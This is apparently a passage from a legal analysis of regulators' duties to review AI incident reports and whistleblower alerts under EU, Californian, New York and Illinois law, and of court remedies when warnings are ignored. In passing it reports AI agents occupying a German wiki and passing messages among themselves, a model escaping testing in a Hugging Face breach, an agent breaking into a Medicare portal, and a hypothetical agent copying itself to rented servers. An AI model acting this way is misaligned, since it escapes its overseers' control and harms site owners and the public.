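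These figures closely follow the EU's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months, or six if they can justify the delay. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act.

Even so, the directive's deadlines almost certainly do not bind the AI Office. They apply to a "competent authority", which the directive defines as a national authority that a member state has designated. A separate paragraph protects people who report to EU bodies from retaliation but sets no deadlines for those bodies. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, supports this reading. It describes the Office as having adopted the directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily,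 and counts the response times among the Office's commitments. AIWI helps AI insiders raise concerns and commented on drafts of the tool's policies. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no deadlines. None of this settles whether a court would hold the Office to its commitments.

Missing the deadline could still have consequences. Under the directive, if someone reports to an authority and it takes no appropriate action within the feedback period, they may go to the press and keep their legal protection. People who report to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to national ones. So if the AI Office failed to act on an employee's warning in time, the employee could probably publish it and stay protected, which may worry officials more than a lawsuit would.

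A national authority that receives an insider's report about a high-risk system will have to meet all the directive's deadlines. It must also follow up on the report, but the directive's definition of "follow-up" includes closing the case. Member states can let authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches, or repeat reports that add nothing new, as long as they tell the sender why. They can also let authorities handle serious cases first when many reports arrive at once, but the time limit for feedback still applies to the rest.

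People without inside knowledge have fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* gives complainants a reference number, and the Office promises to tell them if their complaint falls outside its remit. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate form, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Commission "will examine" what they send. Neither page gives a deadline for replying. PPC Land found that the Commission keeps the personal data in these companies' complaints for ten years after it closes the file, so an ignored complaint would still be available to anyone who later investigated the officials who ignored it.

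These channels give independent researchers no dedicated way to report a developer to the AI Office for breaching Articles 53 to 55, the rules for general-purpose models. The Complaint Tool does not accept complaints about such breaches, the form for them is only for companies that build on the model, and the Whistleblower Tool is only for people with a professional connection to the provider. A researcher who finds another company's agents operating uncontrolled on a website could write a letter. The Commission promises in its general code of conduct to reply to letters within 15 working days, but it could keep that promise without acting on the report.

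### California, New York and Illinois

California's rules are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code (added by SB 53 and reproduced by Counsel Stack). Under that section, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. The section does not define this review, set a deadline for it, or require Cal OES to acknowledge receiving a report. Cal OES would therefore arguably comply if an official read a report once, four months after it arrived.

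After that, Cal OES doesn't have to do anything about a particular report. It or the Attorney General "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The only mandatory instruction about sharing is that, when they do so, they "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients leaves out the businesses that use the model, such as the second hospital chain in the earlier example, though the section doesn't forbid Cal OES from warning them in some other way.

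The most urgent alerts may not reach Cal OES first. A developer has 15 days to report an ordinary critical safety incident to Cal OES, but if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force or another public safety agency. This makes sense if a building needs to be evacuated, but the section doesn't specify what the police should do with a warning about an AI model or direct them to pass it to Cal OES.

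Cal OES also receives risk summaries that it has no express duty to read. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Section 22757.13 requires the agency to provide a confidential way to submit these summaries and to restrict access to reports about internal use, but the duty to review covers only critical safety incident reports. A summary could describe a worrying trend well before any incident, and Cal OES would comply with the section if it stored the summary securely without reading it.

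Cal OES will send annual reports to the Legislature and the Governor starting in 2027. The reports must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They cover only incidents that Cal OES "reviewed", so they won't count a warning from the public that nobody chose to read, and legislators can't learn from them how many alerts the agency ignored.

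Cal OES can reduce the number of reports it receives by designating a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated federal rules then counts as complying with the state's, even if the federal rules don't require any report to California. This sensibly spares a company dealing with an emergency from filling in the same form twice. But California would know less about incidents than it does now unless the federal recipient passed the reports on. Cal OES "shall revoke" the designation if the federal rules stop meeting the conditions.

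New York and Illinois, which use the same verbs, don't set a deadline for reviewing reports either. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, so its officials will hear about incidents sooner. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make regulations, and it could use that power to set itself a timetable for reviews.

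Illinois sends each developer's report to two offices, which makes it more likely that someone will read it carefully. But each office may also assume that the other is dealing with it. The Medicare email shows how easily a warning can stay with people who see only their own part of the problem.

The table compares the duties of the recipients. "None" means that the provisions on handling the report set no such requirement.

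| Regime | Recipient | Acknowledgment | Deadline for officials | Is action mandatory? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | None | Seven days | "Appropriate measures"; a reasoned finding of no serious risk is probably enough | None, but the Commission must hear of every incident |
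| EU, most capable models | AI Office | None | None | No | None |
| EU, qualified alert from the scientific panel | AI Office | None | Two weeks from a complete alert | Must evaluate and decide; may close the alert | Not clearly required |
| EU, AI Office's Whistleblower Tool | AI Office | Seven working days, by its own promise | Feedback in three months, or six exceptionally, by its own promise | No | None |
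| EU, insider reports to national authorities | Authority that the member state designates | Seven days, with narrow exceptions | Feedback in three months, or six if justified | Must follow up diligently; may close the case | None for individual reports |
| California | Cal OES | None | None | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None | None | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's | Anonymised annual report |
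| Illinois (from January 2027) | Attorney General and emergency management agency | None | None | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's | Anonymised annual report |

### The German wiki

The European Commission had several chances to use these rules in 2026. One simple case was in September, when it confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had occupied the site for two months, written about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks by then.

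Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The demand is reasonable, and it suggests that someone at the Commission was reading OpenAI's report for its substance. Regnier did not say what the Commission itself would do, beyond remaining "in close contact" with the company. TNW notes that the Commission had announced no enforcement step and that receiving a report did not require one.

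Regnier also declined to say when OpenAI had sent the report. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported "without undue delay" or how long the Commission has had to consider the report. Withholding the date of receipt protects the regulator as well as the company, whatever the reason.

OpenAI may not even have had to report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. This uncertainty mattered a lot to OpenAI, which could be fined for reporting late, but little to the Commission, which could have decided whether to use its powers to respond either way.

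The researchers who discovered the agents had no dedicated channel for reporting a model's developer. Their discovery became public, and TNW notes that the AI Office had not spotted the agents itself.

### The Hugging Face breach, in Brussels and California

The Commission heard about the Hugging Face breach shortly before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on Sunday 2 August. Until then, it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic questions but could not compel them to answer. Its officials told reporters on 31 July that they would see whether they needed "to follow up more formally" on what the two companies had told them, Reuters reported.

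The European Commission used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients. It sent a separate set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 other companies.

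The requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received on the scientific panel's advice may have been a new round in October. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the panel on 9 October and publicly confirmed the investigation. But it lists the same subjects as the August requests, so she may only have been announcing what the Office had already done. The Commission took about four weeks from its officials' remarks to start a formal inquiry if the August requests went to the two companies, and more than ten if they didn't. Neither delay would break the law. There is no sign that the panel voted for a qualified alert, which would have required a decision within two weeks of the alert being complete.

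The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient to account for how serious the incidents were. If the report is right, the delay had a downside, because the Office had spent part of the summer collecting answers that it then had to request again, this time with the threat of a fine for misleading or incomplete ones. Starting with informal contact was still sensible, since the Office had no other option before August and a company will often say more to an official who is not yet threatening it.

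The companies may yet argue that the Commission had no power to ask. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This is a sensible position for a safety regulator, though it stretches the wording of the act. If the EU's courts rejected that position, OpenAI's early warning about Hugging Face would turn out to have been voluntary, and the Commission could have trouble using its powers to follow up on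 the warning.

In California, the officials thought the same breach fell outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to Cal OES. If OpenAI had reported it anyway, Cal OES could have argued that it had no duty to review the report, because that duty covers reports of critical safety incidents. But someone would have had to read the report to determine that it didn't describe one. The breach will presumably also be missing from the state's first annual report, which only has to cover critical safety incidents.

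## Whether a court can order a regulator to act

Someone who thinks a regulator is neglecting an alert can ask a court to order it to act. Such an order doesn't compensate anyone, so it is mainly useful before harm occurs. Judges in the United States and Europe are fairly willing to make an authority consider a problem and reach a decision, but they rarely tell it what to decide. The rulings come from fields such as drugs, public land and data protection, so lawyers would have to apply them to AI by analogy.

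### Refusing to enforce

The starting point in U.S. federal law is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners whom Texas and Oklahoma planned to execute by lethal injection complained to the FDA that nobody had tested the drugs for that purpose, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused. An appeals court called the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

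The Court reasoned that an agency must weigh its chances of success and whether its staff would be better employed on another case, which it can do better than a judge. An agency that does nothing also coerces nobody and leaves no action for a court to examine. A decision not to act also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to charge someone, which American courts have long left to the executive.

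The argument about resources applies well to a small office sorting AI alerts. The argument about coercion is weaker, since a company whose servers a rogue agent has entered can be harmed even if the regulator coerces nobody. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the majority had invented the presumption. He would have let judges review refusals but defer to a sensible explanation, such as more pressing work elsewhere. The FDA would still have won, but it would have needed an explanation that a judge could assess.

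The presumption protects safety regulators even when the stakes are high. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court refused to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision not to take enforcement action. The court found no standard for judging that decision in either the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's own regulations. Courts that defer to the regulator on nuclear safety are unlikely to intervene more readily in cases about language models.

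Legislatures can override the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. The Court's example in *Heckler* was a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and must sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open whether judges could review a refusal based solely on an agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction. This could matter for AI because officials may well decide that an unfamiliar incident falls outside their statute, as California's did with the Hugging Face breach.

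### What a court can compel

The federal Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management under the Act, arguing that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage land it had to keep suitable for wilderness designation.

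The bureau's duty to protect the land was mandatory, but the groups lost unanimously. The Court held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, but the bureau could protect the land in many ways. If judges enforced such broad goals, they would be supervising the agency's daily work. If a statute gives an agency six months to issue regulations, a court can order it to issue them but cannot dictate their content. A general duty to protect the public from dangerous AI would therefore be very hard to enforce, while a duty to review a particular report would be much easier.

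The groups also relied on the bureau's own plan, which promised to monitor the area. The Court held that such statements do not usually bind an agency, and predicted that enforcing them would lead agencies to write much vaguer plans. If an AI regulator published a target of reading every report within two days, a court probably could not order it to meet that target, at least under federal law.

Agencies have less freedom to refuse to make a rule than to decline to enforce the law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) considered the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that it had no power to regulate them, and that doing so would be unwise even if it did. The Court concluded that judges could review such refusals, though only with great deference, because they are less frequent than decisions not to enforce,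 more often involve legal questions, and require a public explanation.

The statute required the EPA to judge whether the gases contributed to dangerous pollution. The EPA lost because its reasons, which included voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations, did not address that question. The Court required the agency to give reasons that fitted the statute, but did not order it to regulate. In 2009 the EPA found that the gases did endanger the public.

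Someone with evidence about a dangerous type of model might therefore do better to ask for a general rule than for action against one developer. They would first need a statute requiring the agency to regulate the risk, and no federal law clearly does this for the most capable models. They would also need standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court accepted that a remote risk of catastrophe could support standing if the order sought would reduce it. But the Court also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state, and in *United States v. Texas* (2023) it held that even two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests.

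### How late is too late

Many duties have no deadline, and in those cases federal judges usually apply six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). They ask whether the time taken is reasonable, guided by any timetable in the statute. They tolerate less delay when health or welfare is at stake than in disputes about economic regulation. They also consider who suffers from the delay and how badly, and what other work the agency would have to put off. The claimant does not have to prove bad faith.

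The health factor would favor ordering a regulator to act on an ignored AI alert. The competing work factor might weigh against it, since an office that handles only catastrophic risks could say that every file in the queue was urgent.

The orders can be mild. The Federal Communications Commission had spent almost five years on one dispute over refunds from the telephone company AT&T and nearly two years on another. The D.C. Circuit gave the agency 30 days to say when it expected to finish and told it to report its progress every 60 days.

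The same court was firmer in a case about endangered fish. Environmental groups had petitioned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1997 to consult the national fisheries service about hydropower dams, and had waited more than six years for an answer. In an opinion by Judge Henderson (2004), the court gave the commission 45 days to respond to the petition but did not order the consultation.

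The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* finds no strict rule for how long a delay is too long, and warns that outcomes are hard to predict. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the factors malleable and increasingly ineffective, and want courts to look more systematically at how an agency works and what deadlines Congress set. In February 2026, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether judges should drop the factors and apply the statute's own words, and whether a claim ends if the government takes the delayed action during an appeal. If it does, an agency can wait until somebody sues, act during the appeal and avoid a ruling.

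All these cases took years. The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare portal took about an hour.

### Suing the European Commission

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) provides an "action for failure to act" against EU bodies. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. Member states and other EU institutions can bring these cases freely, but a person or company can complain only that the institution failed to address a binding act to them.

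Sweden won such a case against the European Commission in the General Court of the European Union (*Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, 2015). Legislation required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and argued that its draft had attracted scientific criticism and that it needed to study the effects of its options. The court rejected both arguments because the duty was "clear, precise and unconditional", but it could only declare that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost two years after the judgment.

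Private complainants usually have less success. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a company wanted the Commission to bring proceedings against a member state. The judges held that the Commission could choose whether to do so, so no individual could require it to take a particular position. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the same approach in a case brought by a Mr Clarke. Individuals could complain about an institution's failure to adopt a measure only if they could have challenged that measure in court had it been adopted. These cases concerned proceedings against countries, but the Commission has a similar choice over whether to open a case against an AI company.

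The Commission can also defeat a failure-to-act claim by responding to the complainant. According to a case summary on Lexploria, an institution has not failed to act merely because it took a different measure from the one the complainant wanted. A short letter declining to investigate may be enough to defeat the claim, though some complainants can challenge the letter itself. In *Koelman v Commission* (1996), which arose from a competition complaint, the court said it would check such a refusal for factual mistakes, legal errors, manifestly bad assessments and abuse of power.

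The Commission is more vulnerable to a legal challenge when it says nothing. Ryanair wrote to it several times in 2005 and 2006, alleging that Italy was unlawfully subsidising Alitalia, a rival airline. Ryanair got no reaction, so it sent a formal demand and then sued. Lexgo's *European Court of Justice upholds finding that the Commission failed to act* reports that Ryanair won because the Commission had never defined its position. The final ruling, in 2013, established only that the Commission should have answered Ryanair.

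### The data protection comparison

People who complain to a data protection authority have a much better remedy. Under Article 78 of the General Data Protection Regulation, they can go to a national court if the authority does not handle their complaint, or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months.

The leading case on what complainants can demand in court began when a company reported itself, much as an AI developer would. According to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), a German savings bank told the authority in Hesse in November 2019 that an employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. Neither the bank nor the authority told the customer, who found out by chance and complained the following July. The authority questioned the bank and decided in September to take no action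 against it. The employee had been disciplined and had confirmed in writing that she had not kept the data or passed it on. The customer went to court to demand that the authority fine the bank.

The Court of Justice held that an authority must handle complaints with due diligence and respond appropriately to any breach it finds. It must use its powers when doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, but the customer had no right to have the company fined. Exceptionally, an authority can do nothing if the company has already put things right and taken steps to prevent a repeat. National courts can fully review the authority's decision. This review goes well beyond *Heckler*, since a German judge can examine whether doing nothing was justified.

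Claimants in AI cases cannot simply rely on this remedy. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account, but it contains no equivalent of the three-month rule. An AI developer that reported an incident and promptly fixed its model could also argue, like the bank, that no sanction was needed.

Courts sometimes order a regulator to take a specific action, usually when the law requires that action after a certain finding. The Secretary of Labor had to sue after finding probable cause, and a market surveillance authority must ban or recall a product if it finds that the product presents a serious risk. However, judges are reluctant to make these findings for officials. An order to consider the evidence is still useful, because officials who must write down their reasons may find it hard to justify doing nothing, and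 a judge may later be able to review those reasons.

### An Article 73 report on the eighth day

Suppose the French authority in the Lyon example never opens the provider's report about the emergency call, and the seven days run out. Article 265 covers only EU bodies, so the case would go to a French administrative court. The claimant would have a strong argument because the duty is mandatory and has a fixed deadline. The court could order the authority to assess the system, decide on measures and notify the Commission of the incident. It would be much less likely to order a recall, because nobody would yet have established a serious risk.

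The caller's family could probably sue in France, and another city's emergency service that used the same software perhaps could too. German courts would be stricter, because claimants there generally have to show that the rule they rely on protects them individually and not just the public. French judges can act within 48 hours if an authority's failure seriously and plainly threatens a fundamental freedom, such as the right to life. This procedure would be useful if other cities were still running the system.

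The family would know about the death but might not know that the provider had reported it, or when the seven days began. The AI Act requires authorities to protect companies' confidential information, so the authority might not tell them. The provider would know the date, but it has little reason to ask a judge to make its regulator act sooner.

### An unread report at the AI Office

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office under Article 55 that one of its agents has copied itself to rented servers, and an official files the report without reading it. A claimant would have to sue under Article 265. The AI Act does not expressly require the Office to read the report, so the claimant would have to rely on the general principle that EU institutions must examine matters carefully and impartially. They would argue that the Office cannot properly decide whether to use its powers if it ignores what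 companies tell it. Even if this argument succeeded, the court could only declare that the Commission should have considered the report. It could not order the Commission to evaluate the model or impose a fine.

A member state or the European Parliament could sue without showing that the agent had harmed it. A member state's case would be stronger if the scientific panel had sent a qualified alert, which the Office has to evaluate. The company that owned the rented servers would find it hard to sue, because the Commission would address any demand to the developer. A business that built its products on the model would have a better chance, since Article 89 gives it a right to complain. If the Commission never replied, the business could cite Ryanair's case, although the rules on state subsidies give complainants a stronger legal position.

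People must know a report exists before they can call on the Commission to deal with it, and asking for documents may not help. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions but cannot give them binding orders. In one case, the Ombudsman (2026) recommended that the Commission consider releasing a report by the social media platform X on its compliance with EU rules. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, relying on a general presumption against disclosure, even though the law required the report to become public eventually. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's failure to take a final decision* (2026) concerned a request for documents that the Commission had not answered in time. The Ombudsman closed that case once the Commission replied, without considering whether the reply was right.

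### An unopened report in California

Suppose Cal OES receives an incident report from a developer and nobody opens it. The federal Administrative Procedure Act does not cover state agencies, but California courts can issue a "writ of mandate" to make officials perform a duty. Much as in *Norton*, a judge can make officials exercise their discretion but normally cannot tell them how. The duty to review a developer's report is specific enough for a court to enforce. A court could not order Cal OES to send the report to the Governor, since that step is optional. Cal OES might argue that it cannot be late without a deadline, but it would have trouble defending months of delay on a report about a threat to life.

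A petitioner normally needs a personal interest in the outcome. California courts relax this rule for petitioners seeking to enforce a public duty, as the state Supreme Court confirmed in *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011). An AI safety group could therefore probably bring such a case without having suffered any harm.

The group would first have to learn that the report existed. Neither a public-records request nor the state's annual report would reveal an unopened safety report, so the group would probably need a tip from someone at the developer or the agency. If it did sue, Cal OES could read the report the same day and ask the judge to dismiss the case, so the suit could get the report read without producing a court order.

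## Suing the United States or a state over an ignored warning

A person hurt by an AI system may be unable to get compensation from a developer that is insolvent or based abroad. To sue an American agency that ignored a warning, the victim must first overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Congress and the California Legislature have both consented to some suits, but on conditions that defeat most claims over ignored warnings.

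### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Congress consented to some suits against the United States in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act lets people claim money if a federal employee's carelessness injures them or damages their property. They must first file an administrative claim with the agency, usually within two years, and can sue only if the agency rejects it or six months pass without a decision. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

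The United States is liable only where a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the carelessness occurred. This test is odd for a regulator, since no private person licenses vaccines or supervises AI developers. Claimants usually rely on the Good Samaritan doctrine. In most states, nobody has to rescue a stranger, but people who take on the job of protecting others can be liable if they do it carelessly. The claimant generally must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that somebody relied on the protection, or that the rescuer had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim. An agency does not take on the job of protecting people merely by having the power to help them.

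Even a claimant who passes that test can lose because of the act's exception for discretionary functions. The exception bars any claim based on an official's use of discretion, or failure to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so proving that the official made a terrible decision is not enough.

The leading case on this exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988). In May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family sued the United States because one federal body had licensed the vaccine and another had approved the batch.

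The Court set out a two-part test. A judge must first ask whether the official had a choice. If a statute, a regulation or the agency's own policy prescribed a specific course of action, the official had no choice and the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge must ask whether it was based on social, economic or political policy, which is the kind of choice Congress wanted to shield.

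Federal law required the regulators to receive the manufacturer's test data before they granted a licence, so the family could sue over a licence granted without the data. If the regulators had the data but wrongly concluded that the vaccine was safe, the result would depend on whether that conclusion involved a policy judgment, a question the Court left to the trial judge. The regulations on batches let the agency choose how many to check. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, and that staff had knowingly released a bad one. If that was true, the staff had no choice and the exception did not apply. An agency can therefore expose itself to liability by giving its staff a firm rule.

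The justices unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything regulators do. They contrasted two earlier cases. In one, the aviation regulator had certified aircraft after spot checks instead of full inspections, and the exception protected it because it had to decide how to use a limited number of inspectors. In the other, the Coast Guard had made a policy choice to run a lighthouse, but letting the lamp fail was ordinary carelessness. Careless air traffic control usually resembles the lighthouse case, and the government admitted liability for the 2025 air collision over Washington.

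Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considerably widened the exception in *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991). A shareholder in a failed savings institution had sued over how federal regulators supervised its daily business. The Court held that the exception can protect routine operational decisions as well as high-level plans. If the rules give an official a choice, judges must presume that the official based it on policy. The test is whether the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official was actually thinking.

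That wording is hard to apply when an official simply neglects something. An official who skips an alert out of boredom is not weighing any policy, but a government lawyer can nearly always call the omission a decision about how to spend staff time. In 2000, the federal appeals court in New York held that a prisoner hurt by gym equipment could sue if the inspector had merely been lazy or distracted. Other courts have been more generous to officials. The Harvard Law Review's *Federal Tort Claims Act* describes a case in which the Eleventh Circuit applied the exception to an FBI agent's preparations for a raid that hit the wrong house. In 2025, the Supreme Court told the Eleventh Circuit to reconsider. A claim over an unread AI alert would depend heavily on which approach the judge preferred.

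### The Madoff warnings

Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough. Madoff's investment business paid earlier clients with later clients' money. The SEC staff missed the fraud because of incompetence. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced them. The inspector general concluded that proper follow-up at any time from June 1992 could have exposed the fraud well before Madoff confessed in December 2008, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*.

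The investors who sued relied heavily on those findings. In *Dichter-Mad Family Partners v. United States* (2013), the Ninth Circuit adopted a trial court opinion that treated all 450 pages of the inspector general's report as part of the investors' complaint. The report recounts how Harry Markopolos, an analyst in the industry, gave the SEC's Boston office an eight-page complaint in May 2000. A staff member said he had forwarded it to New York, but he hadn't. In March 2001, Markopolos sent a simpler version, which reached New York, where an enforcement lawyer rejected it after a day.

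In May 2003, a hedge fund manager sent the SEC's Washington office a list of signs that Madoff was running a fraud. The team that received it waited nine months to start and never logged the case in the agency's tracking system. It then concentrated on a different offence that its members understood better. The team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body to confirm Madoff's trades but did not send it, because one member thought the documents they got back would take too long to review.

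The trial judge wrote of the SEC's "sheer incompetence" but dismissed the case because the investors had not identified a specific duty that the staff had broken, and because decisions about whom to investigate and how far to go were open to policy analysis. The investors tried again, citing the SEC's enforcement manual, which the judge had ordered the government to hand over. The Ninth Circuit held that almost none of the manual's provisions were mandatory, and that a few mandatory-sounding sentences do not make guidelines binding. The provisions that might have been mandatory had no causal link to the investors' losses.

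In *Molchatsky et al v. United States Of America*, a similar suit in New York, the government argued that investigators use discretion whenever they staff a case, choose which leads to pursue or decide where to look for evidence. The Second Circuit agreed in April 2013, despite its "antipathy for the SEC's conduct". The statute left the SEC free to decide whether, when and how thoroughly to investigate, and the judges treated its decisions about staff time as policy choices. They did not ask whether anyone had sensibly weighed the Madoff complaints against other work. The Fifth Circuit dismissed claims by victims of another large investment fraud, run by Allen Stanford, for the same reason in 2014.

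An AI regulator with a general power to investigate would have much the same protection. If its analysts read ten detailed reports about one model, misunderstood them all and closed the file, people harmed by the model would probably lose a lawsuit against the regulator, even if an official report described every mistake.

### The FBI's tips

On 5 January 2018, somebody close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. The caller described Cruz's guns, his desire to kill people and his disturbing posts, and worried about him "getting into a school and just shooting the place up". The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office. On 14 February, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida.

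Two days after the shooting, the FBI said that its staff had not followed its protocols. In the statement, reproduced in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, the bureau accepted that staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to Miami, where agents would have investigated. This admission is very useful to a claimant because it suggests that staff had no choice about forwarding the tip and that forwarding it would have led to action.

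The families sued, and the government argued that it owed them no duty and that deciding how to handle a tip was discretionary. The judge let the families look for internal rules that would contradict the second argument. That search dragged on, mainly because the government improperly withheld relevant material, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *In re Marjory Stoneman Douglas High Sch. Shooting FTCA Litig* (2020). As a remedy, the judge refused to dismiss the case on the discretion argument, but he let the government raise it again later and never decided whether the exception for discretionary decisions covered the lost tip.

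In August 2020, the judge ruled that the families' allegations were enough for a duty under the Good Samaritan doctrine, according to a report carried by Podhurst, the law firm for one victim's parents. The families alleged that before 2012 a worried caller could speak directly to a local FBI office, and that the central tip line had replaced this. By inviting such calls and then losing one, the FBI had arguably made the students less safe than they would have been without the tip line. The caller also said that she decided not to contact the school or another agency because the operator led her to expect that the FBI would act.

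A state or federal office that runs the only official portal for AI alerts might be in a similar position. If it tells developers and employees to send warnings there and they stop contacting anyone else, a lost warning does more harm than it would without the portal. An automatic acknowledgment would be weaker evidence of reliance than a conversation with an operator, but it might be enough if it promised that somebody would follow up.

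The government settled before trial. The Justice Department (2022) announced that it would pay $127.5 million to resolve 40 cases, averaging about $3.2 million each, without admitting fault.

The government settled the Nassar claims before any judge ruled on them. Lawrence Nassar, a doctor for USA Gymnastics, sexually abused hundreds of patients over nearly two decades. The FBI received allegations against him in 2015, but agents failed to investigate them properly, and he continued to abuse patients until Michigan police arrested him in 2016. White (2024), in *U.S. government to pay $138.7M over FBI's failure to investigate Larry Nassar*, calls this a critical gap. The Justice Department (2024) settled 139 claims for $138.7 million, an average of about $1 million each. These were administrative claims, which people must file before suing, so no court had considered the government's defences.

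### Why the FBI's victims were paid

The Parkland families had a better legal case than the Madoff investors because their main complaint was about a clerical failure, in which a call never reached the people who would have decided how to respond. The SEC's staff had mostly received the complaints but investigated them badly, which the law treats as a use of discretion. The FBI had also received an earlier tip about Cruz, concerning a YouTube comment in which he said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Agents interviewed the man who reported it and closed the file the next month. A suit over only the decision to close that file would have been much more like those against the SEC.

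It is less clear that the government would have lost the Nassar cases in court. Agents normally have wide discretion over criminal investigations, so the claimants would have had to find specific instructions that the agents had ignored. But the claimants had a critical report by the Justice Department's inspector general and a fairly direct link between the FBI's delay and particular victims. CBS News' *Justice Department to pay $138.7 million* reports that they included Simone Biles, Aly Raisman and McKayla Maroney. All three had described the FBI's failures in televised Senate testimony. Arguing that the exception protected those agents might have won the case but badly damaged the government politically.

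Money probably mattered as well. Madoff's clients had lost many billions of dollars, and paying them would have encouraged victims of other frauds the SEC had missed to seek compensation too. The two groups with claims against the FBI were small enough for the government to compensate without committing itself to paying many others, and physical injury attracts more sympathy than investment losses. Nobody outside the Justice Department knows how it weighed these considerations.

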